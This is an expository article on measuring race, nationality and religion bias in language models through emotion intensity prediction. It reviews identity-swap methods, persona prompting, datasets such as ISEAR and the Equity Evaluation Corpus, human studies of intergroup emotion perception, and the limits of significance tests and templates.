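# Measuring bias in language models through emotion intensity prediction across race, nationality and religion

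## What it means to ask a language model how strongly someone feels

Emotion intensity is how strongly a person feels a named emotion, expressed as a number on a fixed scale. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. When given a short account of an event and the name of an emotion, it can estimate the emotion's intensity. Researchers use these estimates to look for social bias by changing only the race, nationality or religion in the input and checking whether the estimate changes.

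*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) explains its method with the sentence "I felt sad when I received job rejections". A model asked to rate the sadness from 0 to 100 might output 80 when the input describes the writer as a white person and 74 when it describes the writer as a Black person (these figures are invented). The rest of the input is identical, so the six-point difference comes either from the changed words or from chance, since many models give slightly different answers when run twice.

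An identity label is the wording that signals group membership, and an identity swap is a pair of inputs that differ only in that label. A single swap shows little because the two ratings may differ by chance, but chance differences should mostly cancel over thousands of events. The remaining difference in mean predicted intensity between two identity conditions, in points on the rating scale, is called the intensity gap. An intensity gap describes a model's outputs. Calling it a bias also requires a view of what the ratings should have been, and researchers disagree about that.

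### Intensity, category and tone

Asking how sad someone was is different from asking what they felt. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt the identity of a person from a particular country and asked for the main emotion they would feel after an event. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma2 answered "Anger" as a person from the United States and "Sadness" as a person from Zambia. These answers differ in category, so the difference can't be measured in points on an intensity scale, and they don't show whether the American's anger is stronger than the Zambian's sadness.

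Valence, or how positive or negative a feeling is, is another separate measure. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so a model could replace one with the other and barely change its valence rating. Annoyance and rage are weak and strong forms of the same emotion in psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, and they differ in intensity. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) studied identity swaps in sentences scored by trained emotion predictors. These systems came from a competition that treated emotion intensity and valence as separate tasks. For the intensity task, systems received a tweet and one of four emotions, and had to give a number between 0 and 1 that best represented the state of the tweet's author. A system could treat two groups differently on one of these tasks but not on another.

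Hou and colleagues also fix the emotion beforehand, so the model predicts only its intensity. They use predicted intensity as a measure of empathy, while acknowledging that empathy has many dimensions and is hard to measure. Their caution is warranted, because a rater can judge that a stranger is in agony without caring.

### How people supply intensity figures

The direct way to measure how intensely someone felt an emotion is to ask them. Nobody else has first-hand access to it, though memory may distort their answer and "very intense" may not mean the same to everyone. The alternative is to have outside annotators read a text and judge the intensity from the words.

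Outside annotators can use a rating scale, but *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on automating this kind of judgment, describes two weaknesses. People prefer different parts of the scale, and one annotator may reinterpret a range of values after seeing more examples. Best-worst scaling avoids these problems by dropping the scale. The annotator sees a small set of texts, usually four, and picks the one with the most of the emotion and the one with the least. If the annotator picks A as the angriest of four tweets and D as the least angry, those two choices order five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) applied the method to whole tweets in *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*.

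Each text i appears in several sets, and its score is

s(i) = (#best(i) − #worst(i)) / #overall(i)

A text's score is the number of times annotators chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they judged it. The score runs from −1 to 1. A tweet that annotators judged eight times, choosing it as the angriest five times and as the least angry once, gets (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* that, for the sentiment intensity of terms, about three best-worst judgments per term were as reliable as ten ratings per term.

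This kind of reliability means that annotators as a group would produce much the same scores again, though they could still be wrong about how strongly the writer felt. Best-worst scores order texts by how much emotion readers find in them, and a score has meaning only relative to the other texts in the collection.

### ISEAR and crowd-enVENT

This research draws mainly on two collections of self-reported events. The psychologists Klaus Scherer and Harald Wallbott directed the older one, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR). As Scherer (1997) explains in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, students recalled a recent situation for each of seven emotions and answered questions about it, and local collaborators translated the descriptions into English. The newer collection is crowd-enVENT, which Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) present in *Dimensional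 Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*. They paid people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to complete sentences of the form "I felt anger when/because...".

ISEAR respondents rated the intensity of their own emotion on a four-step scale. *Evidence for Universality in Phenomenological Emotion Response System Coherence* (Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann, 2007), which reanalysed the answers, lists the steps as not very, moderately, intense and very intense.

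| | ISEAR | crowd-enVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 2,921 students in 37 countries, mean age 21.8 | 2,379 crowdworkers with US, UK, Irish, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand nationality |
| Period | 1984–1992 | March–December 2021 |
| Language | Local languages, with event descriptions translated into English | English, first-language speakers only |
| Emotions | Joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame, guilt | The same seven, plus boredom, pride, relief, surprise and trust, and a "no emotion" condition |
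| Events | One per emotion from each respondent | 6,600: 275 each for guilt and shame, 550 for every other condition |
| Writers' intensity scale | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Readers' intensity ratings | None | 1,200 events, five readers each |
| Described by | Scherer; Matsumoto and colleagues | Troiano and colleagues |

Scherer's ISEAR questionnaire asked for country of origin and religion, so its answers can in principle show what people of a given group report. (Kamruzzaman and colleagues work with 7,665 ISEAR events and 16 countries. They mention 3,000 respondents, but at seven events each, 7,665 events would come from about 1,100 people.) For crowd-enVENT, Troiano and colleagues asked for ethnicity but not religion, and 1,247 of their writers identified as European and 550 as North American. Crowd-enVENT is a good source of short, plain events in English, but it cannot show how strongly Egyptians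 or Hindus feel about them.

The intensity ratings that writers and readers gave in Troiano and colleagues' data could serve as a human reference for a model's ratings, but the two sets are less comparable than they seem. Writers answered "How intense was your experience of the event?", while readers answered "How intense do you think the emotion was?" The larger problem is that Troiano and colleagues had masked the emotion words in the texts, so readers first had to guess the emotion, and they agreed with the writer only about half the time. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (Klinger, 2023) gives an example in which most readers took "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" as sad, while the writer had felt proud. Those readers were rating the intensity of a different emotion from the one the writer rated. A language model that receives the name of the emotion has an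 easier task, so a fair comparison would keep only the readers who guessed correctly.

Troiano and colleagues measured agreement on the emotion labels and on appraisals, which are people's evaluations of an event, such as whether they had control over it. They left out intensity, but they published the individual judgments, so others can measure agreement on it. Hou and colleagues used only the writers' half of the collection, as a source of events.

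Most of the writers' ratings are also high, as expected when people choose which of their own experiences to recount. The mean is 4.0 out of 5 across all thirteen conditions, about 4.2 without the "no emotion" texts, and 4.5 for sadness and for fear. This risks a ceiling effect, where ratings are so close to the top of the scale that differences are hidden. If a model also rates these events near the top, adding an identity label can lower its rating much more than it can raise it.

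Another limit is that a writer's intensity rating applies only to that writer. When an experimenter takes a job rejection that an Irish crowdworker lived through and attributes it to "a Hindu", the person described does not exist. There is therefore no recorded feeling to check the model's answer against, and collecting more ratings would not supply one.

### Where the identity goes

An identity label can describe the experiencer (the person in the text whose emotion the model rates), the role the model plays, or the user. Swapping the experiencer's label tests whether the model attributes stronger feelings to members of one group than another.

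The role is a persona, an identity that the model has instructions to adopt. Experimenters usually place it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the task itself. Hou and colleagues use the plain form "You are" followed by a label such as "a white person". The model under its assigned identity is then the perceiver, the one who does the rating. They write the predicted intensity as

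I(e, g_p, g_exp)

where e is the event, g_p the perceiver's identity and g_exp the experiencer's. An identity swap changes one of the two identities and holds e fixed. If perceiver and experiencer belong to the same group they are an in-group pair, and otherwise an out-group pair. Hou and colleagues vary both identities, which lets them compare the two kinds of pair. Some inputs yield no number, because the model declines to give one. Such a reply is a refusal, and it drops out of the average.

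Kamruzzaman and colleagues ask the persona what "you" would feel, so the same imagined person feels the emotion and judges its strength. If an Egyptian and a German persona answer differently, the difference concerns what Egyptians and Germans supposedly feel. Hou and colleagues instead ask the persona to rate a third person's feelings, so a difference there concerns how Egyptians and Germans supposedly rate other people's emotions. A model might reproduce either stereotype without the other.

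The third place an identity can appear is the user's profile, which contains facts about the user that a chat service may store and add to the input. A user whose profile mentions that they are Muslim, and who writes that they have just had another rejection, is an experiencer. If the same user asks how upset a colleague must be, they are closer to a perceiver, although nobody has told the model to speak as that user. This placement is probably the closest to everyday use, and results from experiments on the other two do not necessarily carry over to it.

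### What the ratings ought to be

In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test, a system should give the same intensity to two sentences that differ only in the race or gender of a person mentioned. This standard needs no human data, but it assumes that two events are equal whenever the rest of the wording is the same. That assumption seems safe for "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler", one of the pride texts in crowd-enVENT. It is less safe for a job rejection, since a reader might reasonably suppose that a Black applicant suspects discrimination and takes the news harder. It is plainly false for an encounter with racism. Crowd-enVENT probably holds fewer such encounters than free recall would have produced, because Troiano and colleagues put racism on a list of topics that later writers about anger had to avoid after it had come up repeatedly.

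Kamruzzaman and colleagues defend a different standard, that a model's predictions should agree with what people in the group report. They think a fair model should reflect the real diversity of human responses, without stereotyping or treating a culture as uniform. This standard allows for real differences between groups, but it is much harder to apply. ISEAR is the obvious source of intensity data, and Wong and Bond use it in *Measuring Emotionality across Cultures* to compare self-reports from 30 nations. But each respondent rated a different event, so a gap between two countries reflects both how strongly people react and what tends to happen to them.

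The human differences are also small. Matsumoto and colleagues found that differences between individuals within the same country accounted for over 90% of the variance in every ISEAR measure they analysed, and usually over 95%. If countries account for 5% of the variance, a typical country average lies about a fifth of a standard deviation from the overall mean. Scherer warns that the respondents were students, many of them fairly Westernised, which may have hidden some cultural differences. Even so, a model that produced very large intensity gaps between nationalities would probably fail both standards.

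When the gaps are smaller, the standards of equal treatment and agreement with people can conflict. If one group really does report slightly more sadness than another after the same event, a model can match that difference only by rating the groups unequally. The conflict is sharpest for personas, where only the perceiver's identity changes. The perceiver's religion cannot alter how sad the experiencer was, so equal ratings seem to be the only defensible answer. But if people rate the feelings of outsiders lower, a model that imitates them faithfully will do the same, and will meet the standard of agreement by reproducing a prejudice.

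Kamruzzaman and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off. They hold that equal treatment matters most in a general-purpose tool, but that a model customised to mirror particular users may copy their biases intentionally, though this is risky. They leave the ideal balance open. Applying the agreement standard to personas requires knowing how people judge the emotions of other groups.

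## What experiments with people found about judging other groups' emotions

Hou and colleagues base their hypothesis on psychological research that found people are more motivated to empathize with their own group than with outsiders. Their main result is that language models give higher intensity ratings to in-group pairs, which they present as a copy of that tendency. They cite *Us and Them* (2011), in which the psychologists Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe review evidence that people respond with less empathy when an out-group member suffers. Empathy in this sense is something the perceiver feels, and people can be biased in it without being biased in how intense they judge someone else's emotion to be.

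### Caring less and judging less

Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, define empathy as reacting to another person's apparent emotion with a matching emotion, such as feeling bad because someone's paper got rejected. They use "intergroup empathy bias" to mean the tendency to react this way less toward out-group members than toward in-group members, without implying that the tendency is an error. They also count the opposite reactions, Schadenfreude (pleasure at someone's misfortune) and Glückschmerz (displeasure at someone's good fortune).

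The first experiment randomly assigned online participants to one of two invented teams, the Eagles and the Rattlers. Some participants read that the teams were competing for a cash bonus, some that the teams would earn it together, and some that each team could earn its own. The 202 people in the analysis then read sixteen one-sentence events, half of them unpleasant, about members of both teams. After each event, such as "Andrew sat in gum on a park bench", they used one slider to rate how bad it made them feel and another to rate how good. The table gives the gap between the teams as d, a difference between two means divided by a standard deviation.

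| Relation between the teams | Feeling bad about misfortune (stronger for in-group) | Feeling good about good fortune (stronger for in-group) | Schadenfreude (stronger for out-group) | Glückschmerz (stronger for out-group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Independent | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.06* |
| Cooperating | 0.12* | 0.20 | 0.11* | 0.03* |

\* Not statistically significant.

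Rivalry strengthens the bias, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest. Cikara and colleagues excluded 74 people who misidentified the relation between the teams. All but two were in the conditions without competition, and almost all of those 72 had said the teams were competing. The lower two rows therefore include only people who accepted that the teams were not rivals.

The most important result for model tests comes from a control experiment in which another 57 people saw the competing teams but were asked how bad or good the event made the protagonist feel. This is close to the question that Hou and colleagues put to a model, and people's answers showed no significant difference between the teams. The evidence is weak because the sample was small, the mishaps were trivial and the teams were new. A non-significant difference also doesn't establish equality, which would take an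 equivalence test (a test of whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance). Still, the result shows that a finding about empathy can't simply be assumed to hold for perceived intensity.

Cikara and colleagues used invented teams because real groups differ in more than membership. Race is associated with status, familiarity and stereotypes, and results for one pair of races often fail to hold for another. People may also hide a racial bias when asked about it directly. A second experiment, with 48 participants, added people who belonged to neither team. Its results suggested that the bias came mostly from antipathy toward the rival team rather than unusual warmth toward one's own, which comparing only the in-group and out-group could not have shown.

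### Weaker emotions in out-group faces

The main evidence that people also judge the intensity of emotions differently across groups comes from studies using photographs of faces. In *Perceived to feel less*, Kommattam, Jonas and Fischer (2019) combined three new studies with nine earlier ones, for which only the embarrassment results had first been reported. The 3,201 participants were white and came from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom. Across nine emotions, they saw less intense emotion in the faces of ethnic out-group members, with a pooled d of 0.33 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.59.

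Suppose that ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). A d of 0.33 is then an average gap of about 7 points. The two sets of ratings overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a random rating of an in-group face beats a random rating of an out-group face about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At the bottom of the interval the gap shrinks to less than 2 points and the figure to 52%. At the top they are about 12 points and 66%. (The values in the table above come from people who rated both teams, so they are not directly comparable.)

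The interval is wide for so many participants. A single experiment that split 3,201 people into two groups would estimate d to within about 0.07. The extra width comes from disagreement between the studies. The pooling method, a random-effects meta-analysis, allows the true effect to vary from study to study, so the average could be positive even if some settings produced no bias or the opposite bias.

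The earlier studies show where some of the disagreement may come from. *We Are Sorry, They Don't Care* (Kommattam, Jonas and Fischer, 2017) used stills from the first moments of short videos, when the expression was still faint. Some participants saw White models and others saw Turkish or Moroccan models, with a neutral caption such as "This person is in a restaurant". They rated how strongly each of four emotions was present, usually from 0 to 100. In seven of ten studies, participants saw more embarrassment in the White faces and more disinterest in the Arab faces. Two studies with a different set of pictures contradicted the prediction, which Kommattam and colleagues attributed to the pictures, which they had tried and failed to validate. The pooled estimate of nine studies includes both.

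The disinterest ratings also complicate the idea of an intensity bias. An averted gaze fits both embarrassment and disinterest, so some participants probably rated embarrassment low because they saw disinterest instead. Their low ratings would then reflect disagreement about which emotion the face shows, as with the masked texts in crowd-enVENT.

### Stronger emotions in out-group faces

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces*, had 40 Chinese students rate the emotional intensity of Chinese and White faces from 1 to 5. The students also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort faces together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Those with a stronger implicit preference for Chinese people gave relatively higher ratings to anger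 (a correlation of 0.47), fear (0.61) and sadness (0.42) in White faces. There was no correlation for happiness.

With 40 people, these correlations are rough, and the one for anger could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The students as a group also rated anger and happiness higher in White faces, but this is weak evidence of bias because the White and Chinese photographs came from different collections, and the White models may have posed with stronger expressions. This problem affects the correlations less because every student saw the same photographs.

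In this study, more prejudiced participants saw more negative emotion in the out-group, whereas white Europeans and Americans saw less emotion in Arab faces. These findings may conflict partly because the emotions tested were different. People who distrust a group may be quick to notice anger in its members but slow to see embarrassment, which is conciliatory. Sadness fits this explanation less well because it isn't threatening, and Wang and colleagues suggest that prejudice affects the perception of negative emotions in general. *Influence of Ethnic Group-Membership and Gaze Direction on the Perception of Emotions* (2013), a study in Germany and China, found that participants tended to see out-group emotions as more pronounced when the person in the picture looked straight at them.

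Difficulty in reading a face can also affect these ratings. In *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions* (Cong, Sauter and colleagues, 2026), 99 Dutch participants were asked to name the emotion in Dutch and Chinese faces while a device tracked their gaze. The odds of a correct answer were 26% lower for Chinese faces. For example, people who got 70% of the Dutch faces right would get about 63% of the Chinese faces right. Participants looked longer at the mouths of Chinese faces and at the eye area and nose of Dutch faces, but where they looked had little to do with whether they answered correctly.

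Cong and colleagues' result is relevant to intensity, although they did not measure it. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* (Liang, van Hout and van Heuven, 2026) found that people rate an emotion as stronger when they have identified it correctly, at least in voices. People could therefore give lower intensity ratings to a group whose expressions they find harder to identify, even if they don't dislike that group.

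### Perceivers from both groups

Most of these studies recruited participants from only one group. If white participants rate the emotions on Arab faces as less intense, the cause could be that the faces belong to an out-group, but it could also be something about the faces themselves or a belief about Arabs that Arabs also hold. To separate these explanations, a study needs participants from both groups to judge the same material.

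Liang and colleagues tested whether listeners hear emotions as more intense in their own group's voices. Dutch and Korean actors spoke a meaningless sentence in eight emotions, and 31 Dutch and 24 Korean listeners rated the intensity from 1 to 4. Both groups rated joy higher in the Dutch recordings, and by the same amount. Dutch listeners gave it 2.89 in the Dutch recordings and 2.35 in the Korean ones, while Korean listeners gave it 3.01 and 2.47. The Dutch actors presumably sounded more joyful, so the Dutch listeners' higher ratings for them are not evidence of an in-group bias. Averaged over all the emotions, each group rated its own language slightly higher, but the direction of the difference varied by emotion, and Liang and colleagues rejected their hypothesis of an in-group bias.

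Studies of pain also show why it matters to include perceivers from both groups. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that White and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain than White people. It traced this belief to perceived status and hardship rather than to race itself. *Race-Based Biases in Judgments of Social Pain* (Deska, Kunstman and colleagues, 2020) found that both White and Black evaluators also judged that Black people would feel less distress than White people from exclusion or unfair treatment.

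The work on social pain is especially close to the model tests because participants read about the painful events instead of seeing them, as the researchers explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They found a belief about Black people that members of both groups hold, rather than a preference for one's own group. A model that learned this belief would therefore rate Black experiencers lower under a Black persona too.

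There is much less evidence on nationality and religion. *Free Your Mind* (2022), a review of research on conflict, describes an experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians both rated the pain of their own group's members higher when the experimenters made group membership explicit. Here the bias ran in both directions. But the two peoples are in open conflict and differ in both nationality and, for the most part, religion, so the result can't show the effect of either nationality or religion alone.

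### Observers compared with the people they judge

A gap between two groups' ratings does not show which rating is closer to what the experiencers felt. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025) compared observers' ratings with the experiencers' own in seven studies with 2,463 participants. In most of the studies, observers rated the emotions as more intense than the experiencers did. The 403 respondents to a preliminary survey had believed the opposite, that others underestimate how strongly they feel.

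In the first study, nine people wrote short accounts of negative or neutral memories and rated ten of their emotions from 1 to 7. When 201 readers rated the writers' emotions on the same scale, their ratings were on average 0.31 points higher than the writers' own (d = 0.35). The difference was 0.40 points for negative emotions (d = 0.52), but there was no reliable difference for happiness and calm. The effect was larger with videos (d = 0.93). Couples who rated each other's mood every evening overestimated negative emotions only slightly, and the difference was significant in only one of the two samples.

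Genzer and colleagues treat people's own reports of their emotions as the truth, but acknowledge that people may understate their feelings. They also tested whether observers simply favour the high end of a scale. When listeners rated their own reactions to a stranger's story, their ratings were no higher than the storyteller's, which counts against that explanation.

The bottom of the scale may still account for part of the excess in the text study. A writer who felt no disgust answers 1, the lowest value, so a reader who gets it wrong can only guess too high. Most crowd-enVENT writers rated their emotion near the top of the scale, so the excess might shrink or reverse for those events.

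None of the seven studies compared groups. Genzer and colleagues suspect that uncertainty explains why people overrate strangers' emotions more than their partners'. If so, people might rate the emotions of an unfamiliar group's members even higher, but *Perceived to feel less* reports the opposite. Even the difference between strangers and partners is uncertain, because the strangers described particular events and the couples rated general mood.

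### Using these results as a baseline for text

The pooled d of 0.33 is a poor comparison for a model's intensity gap. It comes from white perceivers looking at faint expressions on Arab and Western faces. Kommattam, Jonas and Fischer write in their own article for SPSP that the bias is less likely when people know what has happened. Observers who are told that someone has just lost a partner assume extreme sadness whatever the face shows. Model tests always state the event and usually name the emotion too. If their explanation is right, people doing the same task should show a gap smaller than 0.33, and perhaps none.

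The human studies are more useful for showing which patterns to look for. A model's ratings can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each perceiver's group and a column for each experiencer's group. An in-group bias would raise the ratings in cells where the two groups match. A shared belief that Black people feel less social pain would lower the whole column for Black experiencers, whatever the perceiver's group. Overrating of the kind Genzer and colleagues found would raise every cell and leave the differences between cells unchanged, unless ratings reached the top of the scale. People have shown each of these patterns in some setting, so a model's resemblance to "human bias" means little without specifying which bias and in which people.

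A proper baseline would have people from each group read the same events with the same identity labels and rate the same named emotion. The reading studies on social pain come closest, but they cover only two racial groups in one country. These experiments provide no figures for religion on its own, such as how strongly Hindus think a Muslim felt about losing a job.

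## Identity swaps in sentences scored by trained emotion predictors

Researchers used identity swaps before the models they now prompt existed. The first large test used trained emotion predictors, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to do one job, such as scoring the anger in a tweet. Its results are weak evidence about current models, but later studies adopted its design and, with it, several of its problems.

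### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built the Equity Evaluation Corpus to check whether systems meet their standard of equal treatment. It contains 8,640 short English sentences made from eleven templates. Seven templates have one slot for a person and one for an emotion word, giving sentences such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking". The person slot takes 20 first names common among African Americans, 20 common among European Americans, and 20 phrases such as "my mother" or "this man". The emotion slot takes 20 words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, ranging in strength from "annoyed" to "enraged". These seven templates yield 7 × 60 × 20 = 8,400 sentences. The other four contain no emotion word ("I saw Latoya in the market") and supply the remaining 240.

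The person named in a sentence may feel the emotion or cause it. In "Latoya feels furious", Latoya is angry, but in "Latoya made me feel furious", she causes the writer's anger. The systems had also learned to score the emotional state of a tweet's author, whoever else the tweet mentioned. A higher score for sentences with Latoya's name therefore does not show that the system predicts stronger emotion for Latoya herself, only that her name raises the score.

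The systems came from SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition in which 50 teams made 219 submissions. Of these, 183 predicted the intensity of one of the four emotions and 36 predicted valence. The teams also had to run their systems on the corpus, but learned its purpose only after the competition.

To test for race bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad took each combination of template and emotion word and compared the average score for the African American names with the average for the European American names. This gave 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 differences per submission. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference was further from zero than chance would explain. They ran 438 tests (219 submissions, each tested for race and gender). The usual threshold of 0.05 would allow about 22 false alarms in that many tests, so they lowered it to 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

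| Task | Submissions | No significant difference | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Of the 219 submissions, 186 (85%) scored sentences with the two sets of names significantly differently. Most predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names, and more joy and a more positive valence for those with European American names. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this to a stereotype that associates African Americans with negative emotions.

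They did not establish where the pattern came from, but their baseline system indicates that the competition's training tweets alone explain little of it. That system used only the individual words in those tweets, and its race differences were tiny. Except on joy, they were also opposite to the usual pattern: it predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with European American names, and a more positive valence for those with African American names. The teams' systems probably picked up the pattern from other resources, such as word representations learned from large collections of text.

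Kiritchenko and Mohammad found small average differences, below 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale and no more than 0.017 for race. Their reported maximum of 0.34 comes from the gender analysis and evidently excludes one very poor system, whose differences ranged from −1 to 1. On the valence task, each system's race differences spanned at most 0.15. Race comparisons average over 20 names on each side, which reduces the effect of any one name, whereas most gender comparisons are between two single phrases.

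### Significant differences and large differences

The gender results show why a significance test is a poor guide to the size of a bias. These are the figures for anger.

| Result of the test | Submissions | Average difference in pairs where the female version scored higher | Average difference in pairs where the male version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 12 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
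| Female versions significantly higher | 21 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Male versions significantly higher | 13 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The systems that passed the test had differences more than twice as large as those of most systems that failed it. The reason is that the t-test rewards consistency. It computes

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs, here 1,584. Suppose that a system scores the female version 0.042 higher in half the pairs and the male version 0.043 higher in the other half. The differences cancel, and t is about −0.5. Now suppose that another system scores the female version 0.019 higher in two thirds of the pairs and 0.014 lower in the rest. Its mean difference is only 0.008, but t is about 20, when anything above 3.9 counts as significant. (The shares are invented, and real differences would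 vary more, which would bring t down.)

Most of the systems with no significant difference between genders also did poorly on ordinary tweets, so they were probably erratic rather than fair. Swapping one word changed their scores a lot, but not consistently against either gender. The pattern is weaker for race, and it disappears on valence, since the three systems with no significant difference there had average differences of only 0.001 and 0.002.

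The number of pairs also affects whether a difference is significant. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender test on the sentences without emotion words, they had only 44 pairs per system. The average differences for anger hardly changed, but the number of submissions with a significant difference fell from 34 to 3.

All 144 race comparisons use the same 40 names, so a significant result suggests that the gap would persist with different sentences but does not show that it would persist with different names.

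### Classifier confidence reported as intensity

In *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models* (2024, preprint 2023), Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues extended this kind of test to religion. They fine-tuned four language models, BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, by training them further on about 10,000 labelled tweets from the same 2018 competition. The models learned to label each tweet as anger, fear, joy or sadness.

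The identity swaps came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, BITS and CrowS-Pairs. BITS is a small set of template sentences with 72 race pairs. CrowS-Pairs is a set of stereotypes written by crowdworkers, which Kadan and colleagues edited so that only the identity term differed within a pair. The edited set provided 566 race pairs and was the only source for religion, with 104 sentences about each of Christians, Muslims and Jews.

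Their "prediction intensity" is not emotion intensity. For each sentence the classifier produces four probabilities that add up to 1, and Kadan and colleagues take the largest:

score(d) = max(p_anger, p_fear, p_joy, p_sadness)

If the classifier gives a sentence probabilities of 0.5 for anger and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 for the other three emotions, the label is anger and the score is 0.5. The score is the classifier's confidence in its label, so a sentence about mild but unmistakable annoyance could score 0.99, while one that mixes rage with grief could score 0.5. With four emotions, the score can't fall below 0.25. If an identity swap changed the result from joy at 0.9 to fear at 0.9, the formula would give a difference of zero.

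The results therefore show which emotion a classifier detects and how confident it is, not differences in emotion intensity. Confusing the two can be misleading, as with fear in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were more confident about fear when a sentence contained a European American name, whereas most of the 2018 systems predicted higher fear intensity for sentences with African American names. This contrast could come from the different measures, the different systems, or both.

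BERT's clearest difference between religions was in joy. It assigned the joy label to Muslim sentences 0.455 times as often as to Christian ones, and Kadan and colleagues treat any ratio below 0.80 as biased. Their ratios correspond to joy labels for 11 Christian, 7 Jewish and 5 Muslim sentences out of 104 each, so the evidence is weak because the Christian and Muslim counts differ by only six sentences.

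BERT was also more confident about anger and fear in the Muslim sentences than in the Christian or Jewish ones. Across the four emotions and three pairs of religions, 7 of its 12 confidence comparisons were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but Kadan and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. If the threshold is divided by 12, only the differences between the Muslim and Jewish sentences in anger and fear remain significant.

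GPT-2 assigned higher confidence to fear in the Muslim sentences than in the Christian or Jewish ones, with p-values below 10⁻¹² for both comparisons. XLNet showed no significant difference in fear between any two religions.

Kadan and colleagues also took samples of the models' training text and counted how often emotion words occurred in the same sentence as words for each group. In the sample of GPT-2's text, fear accounted for 36% of the emotion words found with Muslim terms and 17% of those found with Christian terms. Fear was more closely tied to Muslims than to Christians in every collection they examined. They take this as a hint that the models absorbed the association from their training text, but it is only a hint, because XLNet learned from some of the same text as BERT and did not show the gap in fear.

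The crowdworkers' sentences exposed more bias than the templates. Kadan and colleagues attribute this to the sentences being closer to real language, but another possible reason is that many of them name no emotion. "Black people can dance very well" gives the classifier no emotion word to use, so the identity term can have more influence. However, such a sentence describes a group, not someone feeling an emotion, so it is less suited to testing predictions of how strongly someone felt.

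### What a first name signals

Swapping explicit labels changes the words that name the group, while swapping first names changes other things as well as race.

*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) examines two other properties of names, their frequency and their number of tokens. Tokens are the pieces into which language models break text, and a common name is often a single token while a rarer one takes several. White male names are the most frequent in training text and the most likely to be single tokens. Replacing Nancy with Nichelle, both of which are in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, may therefore change the name's frequency and token count as well as the race it suggests. The change in token count also depends on the model, since "Nancy" is one token in BERT but two in GPT-2.

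An and Rudinger sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens to separate the effect of race from that of token count. They put each name into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled a BERT model, which gave each name an error profile. If the model treated two groups of names alike, a simple classifier should tell their error profiles apart with no more than about 50% accuracy.

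The measure separated Black from White female names perfectly even when every name was a single token, so race mattered when length was fixed. It could also separate names of the same race and gender that differed in length, so length mattered too. The effects were weaker in the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The measure shows that the model treats the names differently, but not that the model rates anyone's emotions higher or lower.

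A race gap found with names may therefore come partly from how rare the names are. Matching names on frequency and token count would help, though researchers would have to redo the match for every model. An and Rudinger note that first names may also reflect nationality and religion to varying degrees, but they left both out of their study. A name such as Malik may suggest both a race and a religion, and a template test can't show which one moved the score. Explicit labels remove that ambiguity, but prompted models may respond to them differently than to names.

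### The criticism of templates

The best-known criticism is that the results of a test with few templates may depend on their exact wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify sentences as positive or negative. They wrote 40 rewordings of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus and tested each for gender bias again. Thirteen rewordings gave a different result from the original template. Nine lost a significant difference in favour of men, three gained one, and in one the difference reversed direction.

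This is weaker than it first appears, because a result can cross a significance threshold after a very small change, and only one of the 40 reversed. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. One replaced a template about how a person feels with one about the person's situation. The experiment tested gender rather than race, and measured the probability of positive sentiment rather than intensity.

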